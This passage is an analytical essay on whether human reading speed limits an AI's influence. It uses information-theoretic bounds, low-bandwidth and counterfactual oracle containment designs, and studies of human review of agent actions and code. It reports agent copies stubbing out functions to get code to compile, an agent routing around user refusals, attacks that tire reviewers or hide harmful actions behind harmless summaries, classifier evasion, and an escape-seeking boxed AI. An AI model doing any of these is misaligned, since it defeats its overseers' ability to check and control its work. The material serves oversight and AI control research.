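Slow reading does little to restrain a powerful official, but information theory includes some proven limits on what a message of few bits can do. Each limit applies to a particular quantity and holds only under conditions that a real office may not meet.

### How closely an act can follow the facts

Suppose the AI knows which of eight warehouses holds contaminated vaccine, and the ministry official does not. She has three bits of uncertainty. If the AI may send only the letter A or B, it can tell her which half of the warehouses to suspect. She then has a one in four chance of closing the right one, up from one in eight. She cannot recover the other two bits from the letter, however hard she thinks about it.

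The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let W be the situation as the AI knows it, M the message that reaches the official and A her act. If W can affect A only through M, then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; M)

The right-hand side cannot exceed the number of bits in the message, so her act can carry at most that many bits of information about what the AI knows.

The condition that W acts only through M is easy to break. For example, if a warehouse guard telephones her, her decision may fit the facts more closely than the AI's letter alone would allow. The bit count must also include everything she can notice about the answer, such as how long it took to arrive.

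The inequality also covers long exchanges. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) applies it to an analyst who chooses each new test after seeing the results of earlier ones. Her next choice can contain no more information about the quantities she is studying than her whole record of results, and the information in that record is the sum of what each result added. In the same way, ten one-letter answers can give the official up to ten bits.

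On this reading, the third line of the bandwidth argument is a theorem, since the AI's influence cannot exceed what the reader takes in. The theorem limits how closely the reader's act can track what the AI knows, but not how much depends on that act.

### How far a message can shift the odds

An onlooker who knows the habits of both the official and the AI could give odds on what she will do today. If he then sees the AI's message, he will revise them. Call the largest change in the probability of any act, or any group of acts, the shift. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that

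average shift ≤ √(I / 2)

where the average runs over the messages the AI might send, and I is the mutual information between message and act. The formula needs I in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

| Mutual information | Largest average shift the inequality allows | Shift in a simple example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 1 bit | 59% | 50% |
| 2 bits | 83% | 75% |
| 3 bits | no limit | 87.5% |

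In the example with 0.01 bits, the AI's letter shifts the odds of an even choice from 50% to about 56% or 44%. In the other examples, the message determines which of two, four or eight equally likely acts the official takes. With four acts, for instance, the probability of the one she takes rises from 25% to 100%.

The allowed shift in probability reaches 100 percentage points at two nats, or about 2.9 bits. Beyond that the inequality sets no limit, because no probability can change by more. At ten bits per second, a person takes in 2.9 bits in about 0.3 seconds. Human reading speed therefore gives no protection of this kind to anyone who reads for longer than that, and only a cap far below reading speed would.

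A limit on the shift also limits the consequences if the range of possible outcomes is known. If the best and worst outcomes differ in value by R, the shift can change the average value by at most R times the shift. So 0.01 bits can change the average by at most about 5.9% of the range, and one bit by at most about 59%. This supplies the premise that the bandwidth argument lacked, but the effect can still be large when the range is large, since 5.9% of a million lives is 59,000 lives.

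The square root makes the limit weaker than it may look, because a hundredth of the information still permits a tenth of the shift. In the example of the wavering voters, an answer carrying about 0.0003 bits moved each vote by one percentage point, almost exactly as much as the inequality allows.

The baseline for measuring the shift is an AI that sends the same messages equally often but at random, regardless of the situation, not an office without an AI. The inequality therefore puts the effect of the forecaster that always answered "no flood" at zero, although the mayor was much worse off with it than without it.

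In other cases the limit is far above the actual change. The forecaster that always gave the opposite of the truth carried 0.08 bits, which allows a change of up to 17% of the range, or 167 units when outcomes run from 0 to 1,000. But the reversed forecasts raised the mayor's average cost by only 9.9 units, to 11.98 from the 2.08 it would have been if the same forecasts had come at random. The limit can be this loose because it has to hold for every case with that many bits.

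### An average is weaker than a cap

A limit on average information also allows rare disasters. Suppose one of a million possible orders would be catastrophic, only the AI knows which, and the official carries out whatever order the AI names. If the AI names the catastrophic order 7% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, it conveys only about one bit on average about which order is catastrophic.

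Now suppose that guards choose two orders in advance, without knowing which of the million is bad, and let the AI pick between them. The AI can cause a catastrophe only if the bad order is one of the two, which has a two-in-a-million chance. Both arrangements limit the AI to one bit, but the first limit is an average and the second is a cap on what the AI can ever send. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) acknowledges this weakness of mutual information. A low value keeps very improbable accidents fairly improbable but does not give the strong guarantees of stricter measures.

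Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the stricter kind of result for a problem in statistics. Analysts often hold back some data to check whether their findings are real. If an analyst consults this reserve again and again, and adapts her ideas each time, she will eventually find patterns in it that are there only by chance. Suppose the results she has seen so far take k bits to describe. Then there are at most 2^k versions of what she might try next. If each version, fixed in advance, would mislead her with probability at most β, the version she actually tries will mislead her with probability at most

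2^k × β

The same calculation applies to the official. If the AI can choose among 1,024 instructions (10 bits), and each has a one in a million chance of being ruinous, the chance that at least one is ruinous is at most about one in a thousand. Each additional bit doubles this upper bound. At 20 bits it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

SparseValidate, one of the methods that Dwork and colleagues propose, depends on keeping the record of checks short. The analyst asks yes/no questions of the reserve data, and most of her findings pass. If at most five out of 1,000 checks fail, there are about 8.3 trillion possible records, so 43 bits can describe all 1,000 answers. The short record protects her only if each analysis it could lead her to try was already very unlikely to mislead her. If each had a one in a million chance of doing so, 43 bits would still be far too many. With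 a chance of one in 10^15, the total risk stays below 1%.

### How fast information can multiply money

Gambling is a rare case where bits translate directly into gains. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched, and he can still bet at even odds. If the wire makes no errors, each result carries one bit, and he doubles his money on every game by betting all of it.

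If the wire is right only nine times in ten, staking everything would be a mistake. Over ten games he would have a 35% chance of multiplying his money by 1,024 and a 65% chance of losing all of it. In the long run he would certainly go broke. Kelly shows that his money grows fastest if he stakes a fraction q − p of it each time, where q is the chance that the wire is right and p the chance that it is wrong. Here that is 80%. His growth rate, in doublings per game, is then

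G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

which comes to 0.53. This is exactly the number of bits per answer calculated earlier for an AI that is right nine times in ten. A gambler who wins nine of his ten bets ends up with about 40 times what he started with.

If a bookmaker takes no cut, I bits of side information per bet increase the growth rate of a gambler's wealth by at most I doublings per bet, whether or not the odds are fair. Because the limit is on the number of doublings, ten bits can still multiply the gambler's wealth by 1,024. The gambler may receive one bit a week for ten weeks, or all ten at once as the name of the winner in a race between 1,024 equally likely horses.

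Kelly requires that the gambler be able to reinvest his profits and vary how much he stakes. He contrasts this with a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With a perfect wire, that man is ten dollars richer after ten weeks, although he received the same ten bits as the gambler who multiplied his money by 1,024.

The limit applies to gains but not to losses. A gambler who trusts the wire and stakes 80% of his money on its answer keeps a fifth if the answer is false. That is a loss of 2.3 doublings from an answer of at most one bit. Three false answers in a row would leave him with less than 1% of his money.

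Bergstrom and Lachmann's limit on the fitness of organisms has the same form, since it also counts doublings. Most official decisions do not have this form. Kelly writes that putting a value on communication generally requires a cost function, which measures how bad it is to receive one symbol when the sender transmitted another. This function would usually depend on things outside the communication system, so its average could not be equated with Shannon's rate. He chose gambling because it let him avoid an arbitrary cost function.

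### How precisely a system can be held in place

The results that best support the bandwidth argument come from control theory, which studies how to keep a machine or a process in a chosen state despite disturbances. An early one is the law of requisite variety. Suppose any of eight faults may strike a vaccine cold store, and each would push it to a different temperature. If the operator has only one response, eight temperatures remain possible. With two responses she can reduce them to four at best, and she needs eight responses to guarantee a single temperature. In bits,

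variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

An AI that can send the operator one bit per fault can therefore remove at most one of the three bits of variety. The law assumes that different faults lead to different temperatures when she does the same thing. Thick insulation breaks that assumption by absorbing some of the faults, and it needs no messages.

Applied to politics, Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that even a dictator with total authority can regulate his country only with the variety that one person can transmit. This resembles the bandwidth argument, and it holds for detailed control, since he cannot give each village a separate answer to each day's problems. But a one-sentence order can still have a large effect, such as starting a war.

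Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, state the limit in terms of entropy. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the uncertainty about a system's state. Then

ΔH with feedback ≤ ΔH without feedback + I

where I is the information that the controller gathers about the system. Each bit of observation buys at most one extra bit of order. Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. A controller that may only leave it alone or flip it can achieve nothing blindly, because a flipped coin is as uncertain as before. If the controller first observes the switch, which takes one bit, it can always leave the switch off.

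The limit applies only to what feedback adds to control, so it does not restrict blunt orders, which work without feedback. A controller that may force the switch to "off" whatever its position does not need to observe it first. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare such actions to a throttle or a hand brake, which work the same way regardless of what the car is doing. Closing every clinic in a region is an action of this type.

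Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, extend the idea to systems that need constant correction. They prove that the information flowing to the controller each second must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped. For a switch that flips by itself at an average rate γ, and that the controller keeps in the right position for a share ρ of the time, the requirement in bits per second is

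(2ρ − 1) γ log₂ (ρ / (1 − ρ))

If the switch flips about once a second, keeping it right 90% of the time takes at least 2.5 bits per second, and 99.9% takes at least 9.9. A person with a throughput of ten bits per second could therefore keep at most one such switch right 99.9% of the time. With a hundred switches, she would have a tenth of a bit per second for each and could keep them right at most about 59% of the time, little better than chance.

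An AI that works through one reader is limited by how fast she can read and decide. However good its advice, it could not balance a power grid or fly a fleet of drones by telling her what to do from moment to moment. The limit disappears if the AI can control the machines directly, or if the machines correct themselves.

Rough steering takes much less information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria navigate chemical gradients with about 0.01 bits per second, a thousandth of the typist's rate. Their theorem applies to holding a system in a steady state, and they leave moving it from one state to another for future work, so the theorem doesn't cover an order that the official signs once. They also find that a controller may need no information to spread a system over more states than it would occupy by itself. Their examples are particles and microbes, so applying these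 results to human institutions is only an analogy, but it suggests that keeping a hospital running smoothly takes a steady flow of information and disrupting the hospital may not.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Some proposals for containing AI rely on limiting how many bits it can output. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it has the goal of escaping, and that at least one text it could write would eventually get it released. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will choose that text.

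Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a list that people have drawn up in advance, containing only answers they know or strongly believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the paper suggests estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

The oracle also needs a reason to answer well. Suppose the list names ten companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward the oracle by the formula

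R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. Naming the best company earns 1, the third best 0.78 and the worst 0. If the list names research projects, they suggest funding the oracle's choice together with one drawn at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performs.

A short list does not prevent an answer from changing what it predicts. If investors hear that the oracle favours a company, they may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle may be determining the result it appears to describe. They prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it.

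The other design in their paper, the counterfactual oracle, shows that safety need not come from limiting bits. This oracle can give answers of any length. The system occasionally hides an answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gets no reward for persuading a reader. In a small experiment, a neural network of this type learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions but not when the public did, because published predictions changed the profits.

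### One ruinous entry is enough

If someone will follow the AI's answer whatever it is, their worst possible loss is the loss from the worst entry on the list, however many entries the list has.

| Permitted answers | Bits per answer | Worst result of following one |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 approved colours for a leaflet | 10 | An ugly leaflet |
| "Buy A" or "Buy B", with both vaccines tested | 1 | The ministry gets the slightly weaker vaccine |
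| "Keep the stock" or "Destroy the stock" | 1 | The ministry has no vaccine |

The leaflet oracle sends ten times as many bits as the one that rules on the stock, but is far safer. A short list helps because people can examine every entry, but it gives no protection if nobody does. Long lists are harder to vet, and the risk from an overlooked entry grows with their length, as in the formula of Dwork and colleagues.

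Whether an entry is acceptable may also depend on facts that only the AI knows. "No flood" is harmless on a dry night but disastrous when the river is rising. The mayor's oracle meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's standard of safety, which concerns escape, because neither of its two permitted answers would release it from its box. But it fails the mayor's standard, because it may falsely answer "no flood". To make the list safe for her, she would have to make both answers tolerable whether or not a flood is coming, for example by keeping watchmen on the riverbank and buses ready after a "no".

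This makes it doubtful that there is a fixed number of bits people can safely accept. An attempt to find one, in the thought experiment that compares a confined AI to a tic-tac-toe player, would put it somewhere between 1 and 140,000 bits. Readers who would refuse to release the AI whether it answered "yes" or "no" can safely accept one bit. The upper end comes from a game in which a gatekeeper let out the person playing the AI after a conversation of about 14,000 words, counted at ten bits a word.

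The upper figure is generous, because at one bit per character it would be about 70,000 bits, and part of the conversation presumably came from the gatekeeper. It is also evidence only that one person gave way to one long argument. The lower figure applies only to the AI's release. The mayor could refuse to release the AI after either answer and still lose the town because of a single false "no".

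The discussion of the thought experiment included a better use of a small allowance. Researchers would describe ten candidate vaccines to the AI and ask which one to give and how many weeks, from one to twelve, to leave between the two doses. The answer is one of 120 combinations, or about seven bits. The researchers would then run an ordinary clinical trial before giving the vaccine to the public. If the AI is honest, it saves them years of searching, and if it isn't, they lose the time and money spent on one trial. Most of the protection comes from the trial, which would work just as well if the list of candidates had a thousand entries.

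### Repeated questions

Limiting the bits in each answer does not limit the total across many answers. Five yes/no answers can single out any letter of the alphabet or a space, so 7,500 can spell out any 300-word text. At one answer every two seconds, that takes a little over four hours. Few people would question an oracle that way, but an office that asks it 50 ordinary yes/no questions on each of 220 working days receives up to 11,000 bits a year. Its staff will build some answers into later questions and plans, and may end up with a result that nobody would have accepted as a single proposal.

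In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They consider each half safe, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. If both oracles would benefit from a dangerous combination, each could supply its half. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions presents the same problem.

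Their remedy is an oracle that maximizes only the reward for its next answer, so that it has no incentive to prepare for later ones. People should also settle whether each answer was right before they ask the next question. This works when people can divide a question into parts and check the answers one at a time. When the first half of an answer makes sense only together with the second, people can't check either half until both have arrived. The design also assumes that its builders can control the oracle's objective, which a limit on bits does not ensure.

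*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing instead. People would ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and would check perhaps a thousand of the oracle's answers, chosen at random after it has given them. If all thousand were right, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its answers were wrong. That is reassuring if the oracle makes mistakes at random. But if it answered 11,000 questions in a year and lied once, on the question that mattered most, a random sample of a thousand would have only about a 9% chance of including that answer. The office would do better to check every answer that a great deal depends on, however few bits it contains.

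## Human approval of long machine work

One approval can start more work than the person giving it has time to specify or check. Suppose the health ministry takes its AI out of the locked room and connects it to the software that orders and ships vaccine. The AI proposes a new way to distribute stock among 1,000 warehouses, in a 300-page plan with a 200-word summary. The official reads the summary in 50 seconds, looks at two pages of the plan and approves it. Over the next month, the software places 20,000 orders that she never sees.

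The approver's reading speed limited how much of the plan she took in, but not how many orders followed. Whether reading speed limits the AI's influence depends on what she does with proposals she has no time to read.

### Machine work per hour of human time

Loosmore proposes a ratio for work that a person hands to an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself:

L = H / (t_planning + t_interruptions + t_review)

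H is the number of hours of human work that the agent replaces. The other terms are the hours a person spends specifying the task, answering the agent's questions and checking the result. If the agent replaces 200 hours of clerical work on the new distribution plan, and the official spends an hour giving instructions, half an hour answering questions and half an hour checking the result, L is 100.

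Loosmore argues that human speed caps this ratio for a single task. As the person and the agent build up shared context, the agent needs to ask less, and automatic checks can take over the review, so both of those times could shrink towards zero. Planning time cannot, because every task contains something new that the person has to convey. The highest possible ratio is therefore

L_max = H × ρ / I

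where I is the new information in the task and ρ is the rate at which the person can convey it. Say a task would take people 1,000 hours and contains 36,000 bits of new information. At ten bits per second she needs an hour to convey it, so the ratio cannot exceed 1,000.

Recurring tasks can exceed this cap. If the same task runs every month and nothing changes, one hour of planning covers twelve runs, and the ratio for the year reaches 12,000. The total still depends on how much planning people have done, and somebody has to spend time updating the instructions when circumstances change.

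Loosmore offers a framework but no measurements, and lists how to measure the new information in a task as an open problem. The formula also assumes that the agent succeeds. Because the ratio rises whenever review time falls, an official who stops checking the results scores higher than one who checks them carefully. A high ratio may mean that good automatic tests have replaced the official's checks, or that nobody is reviewing the results.

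*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) is less optimistic about automatic checks. It assumes that a certain share of each task is new, and concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Tests reduce the effort, but it still grows in proportion, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal which answer is right. On this account, a plan twice as long takes the official twice as long to specify, unless the added part is routine.

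### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real case with a high ratio. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and until this year it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Sumner, used the AI model Claude to translate that code into another language, Rust. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

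Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this by hand. At 2,000 working hours each, that is 6,000 hours. If he worked between 8 and 16 hours on each of the 11 days, Loosmore's ratio is between 34 and 68. This figure is rough, and the estimate of a year is Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025.

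All three of Loosmore's kinds of human time appear in the account. Before any translation started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to carry common patterns over from one language to the other. He was interrupted two minutes into the main run, when the copies of Claude began to undo one another's work and he had to change their instructions. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Someone had to notice this before it could be corrected. Sumner then redirected the 64 copies by adding a one-sentence rule that told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

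The translation added 1,009,272 lines. At five words a line and 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 350 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days, so Sumner cannot have read everything before he approved it. He read a good deal of the old and new code side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. For the rest, he relied on those reviewers, two for every line, and on an existing test suite with more than a million checks. After the tests passed on all six platforms, he tried some commands himself and merged the translation.

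The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code and concludes that the translated code now runs on millions of devices. Releasing the code to users took several more decisions after it was merged.

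This task was unusually easy to hand over because the old program specified what the new one had to do, and tests could check most of it automatically. The ministry has no older version of a new vaccine policy to compare it with, and no tests that would reveal a bad policy in an afternoon.

### What a yes or no can carry

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a request conveys at most one bit, and less if she nearly always gives the same answer. If she rejects one request in twenty, the entropy of her verdict is

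−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her verdict conveys at most 0.29 bits of information, however long the text she is judging, even though a 300-word request contains about 1,500 bits. A hundred such verdicts give the AI at most 29 bits about her judgement. She conveys more if she explains her reasons or edits the proposal.

Claude Code normally asked users for permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

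| Verdict | Share rejected | Most bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission for one action | 3% | 0.19 |
| Reviewer who rejects one in twenty | 5% | 0.29 |
| Claude Code, plan for a whole task | 39% | 0.96 |

A verdict on a plan can therefore carry about five times as much as a verdict on a single action, and people judge far fewer plans than actions. This suggests that a slow reader should spend her time on plans. But a plan does not show everything the agent will do, and a harmful command may appear only when the agent carries out the plan.

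A reviewer who rejects only 3% of requests may be careless, or may be catching every bad request because only 3% are bad. To find out whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers overall rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

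Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, and that a person stops 13.6% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the safe ones. Among the requests she approves, about 0.89 in a thousand are still dangerous. Her approval has lowered the risk by only about a ninth. (This combines the testers' results with the rejection rate of ordinary users, so it is only a rough guide.)

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. Since August 2026, a second AI system, called a classifier, has by default decided most of the requests that users with individual and small-team subscriptions used to see. In the same test, the classifier stopped 937 dangerous commands, or 89% of them. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. However, the testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

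People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's requests as it worked approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond their task (40.3%) and stopped the other 60% or so. The actions and participants differed from those in Anthropic's study, and the gap between the results shows how much human review depends on the setting. Writing rules in advance would save people from answering each request, but in the first randomised sample, it blocked 25 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than reviewing each request did.

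Reading an approval request faster or more carefully does not help when the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show the action's effects. One such request contained only a command to run a script called setup.py. The command takes a second to read, but the script could contain any instructions.

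A refusal may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by a different route. The person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Each refusal ruled out one action but left the agent many others that would achieve the same thing.

### Feedback as a narrow channel

Developers also use human verdicts to train AI systems, so the small amount of information in a verdict affects what an AI can learn about people's wishes. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first forms a judgement from what she wants, then expresses it in a form the AI can observe, such as a click or a comment. The channel can carry no more information than the stage with the lower capacity.

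From this, Cao derives a lower limit on the AI's error. Suppose a person may want any one of M equally likely things, each calling for a different action, and let C be the capacity of her feedback in bits. In the simplest case, the chance that the AI chooses wrongly is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

If there are 1,024 possibilities for what a person wants and her feedback carries four bits, the AI will be wrong at least half the time, however clever it is. Cao concludes that collecting more examples cannot overcome this limit while the feedback's capacity stays the same, which is true when each example concerns a different wish. Asking her more questions about the same wish would help, but it takes more of her time. If each verdict carries at most 0.29 bits, she would need to give at least 35 to single out one possibility in 1,024.

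Cao also argues that once an AI has learned what the feedback contains about people's wishes, further training teaches it the quirks of the feedback. He connects this with reports of AI systems that flatter their users. If a tired official approves anything with a confident summary, an AI trained on her approvals may learn to write confident summaries. Cao derives these results from a mathematical model of feedback, without measuring the capacity of real reviewers. But they identify a harm from slow or hurried review that the bandwidth argument leaves out. An AI that receives little information from people has less chance to learn what they want, but is no less able to act.

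### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the ministry's AI writes 100 proposals a day and each takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. In an eight-hour day, the official can read 48.

The ministry may decide that no proposal takes effect until she has read it. Another 52 proposals then pile up every day, and after 20 working days 1,040 are waiting. A faster AI would only lengthen the queue. The bandwidth argument is right here that her reading speed limits how many proposals can take effect. But it does not limit how much each proposal can do, and one of the 48 she reads each day may be an order to destroy the vaccine stock.

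Or she may approve all 100, which leaves her less than five minutes for each. Her reading speed then limits how much she knows about the proposals, but not how many are carried out. If the AI wrote 1,000 a day, software would carry out all 1,000.

According to *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery with AI, when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how fast people or machines can check. Claude Code's old default also made work wait for checks. It asked for approval so often that users could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, its users now complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting). This fits the idea that waiting had held the agent back,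 though more enthusiastic programmers may also have been more likely to switch the mode on.

Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such choices to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) works through what happens when output grows but people's capacity to check it stays fixed. If machines can check 20% of the output and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If output then doubles, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%. For an initial output of 100 items, the number left unchecked rises from 40 to 120.

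### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
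| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level. Part of that increase may have had other causes, and the main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is 1.46 times. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, which doubled the load on each.

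As the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a human review more than doubled, and the number without one grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 22% longer from start to finish than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The queue for careful review never returned to its earlier speed. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which bypassed the queue.

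He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. Perhaps the AI reviewers worked well, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught few problems. These measures would miss a weakness that appears only after a year, and the company would be slower to find such a weakness in code that no employee had read closely.

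Reviewers in public software projects show the same mixture of delay and approval. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer backlogs and were approving partly out of habit. The agents' code may also have improved over those months, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

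Other evidence is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap vanished after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's in early 2024, so the agents probably explain only part of the difference.

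Unlike these studies, an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), deliberately put participants under time pressure. It measured how far they moved their own estimates towards an AI's advice, and the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase was modest, and the study had only 28 participants. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

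People can also supervise in ways that approval rates do not measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted them more often. An official who watches the warehouse figures and stops the orders when something looks wrong may supervise better than one who clicks "yes" 100 times. This works only if she can see the problem in time and the orders can be reversed. The same report also warns of attacks that tire reviewers with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

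### Slow institutions

AI work may have to wait for institutions to change as well as for people to read it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually because people and institutions take a long time to adapt to a new technology. A hospital, for example, has to rewrite procedures, train staff and settle who is liable before it lets software order drugs. AI cannot skip these steps by itself, however fast it writes.

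The company that He and colleagues studied gives this view some support. It paid for AI tools without limits and its management wanted them used, yet output did not nearly double until the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted the tools, and most of the gain came after longer use. In code from before 2022, the average gain from adoption was only 12% and could have been chance, compared with 44% in newer code. He and colleagues compare this with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms reorganised their work. A health ministry with old systems and stricter rules would probably take longer to see such gains.

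Some institutions have good reasons to keep waiting for human approval. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human time for checking as scarce, and notes that liability and insurance affect how much an organisation will spend on checking. For example, a ministry that must answer in court for every wrong shipment has a reason to keep human approval despite the delay.

But slow adoption is only a delay. Ten months after it set its target, the company had nearly doubled its output per developer, partly by reducing the share of changes that a human reviewed. Once an institution has reorganised in this way, the years that took do not slow the next order. Some changes also don't need an institution's consent. Anthropic announced on 7 August that automatic approval would become the default for many of its users, and the change began a week later. Those users could switch back, but nobody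 had to persuade them individually to adopt it.

Slow institutions also protect against different things than slow reading does. They give people time to notice a bad system before they depend on it, but they do little to stop a harmful order inside a system people already trust, because the approvals, budgets and lorries are already in place.

### Output that no person reads

Much of what an AI writes never reaches a human reader. In the translation of Bun, copies of Claude produced 690 million tokens. At 0.7 words a token, one person would need almost four years without sleep to read them. Compilers and test programs processed the code, other copies of Claude read and criticised it, and people saw only a small part. Even the exchange between author and reviewer can run without a person on one side. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated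 edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

The bandwidth argument's first premise is false for output of this kind, because the AI can affect the world without a person reading its text. How much the AI writes, and how much other software does with it, are limited by computing power, the permissions people have granted and any automatic checks, rather than by human reading speed.

Automatic checks can keep up with machines, but they also make mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples designed to get past it. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of them. A classifier that serves a million users also tends to miss the same command for all of them, like the forecaster that the 1,000 mayors shared.

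Machines can also reduce a large output to an amount that people can read. Sumner reports that since the translation, a program has fed unusual inputs to Bun's code around the clock, running it 100 billion times. The program passes each fault it finds to Claude, which writes a correction for a human to review. So far this has produced around 15 pull requests. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in two and a half hours. This review would not reveal faults that the program missed, however fast the person read.
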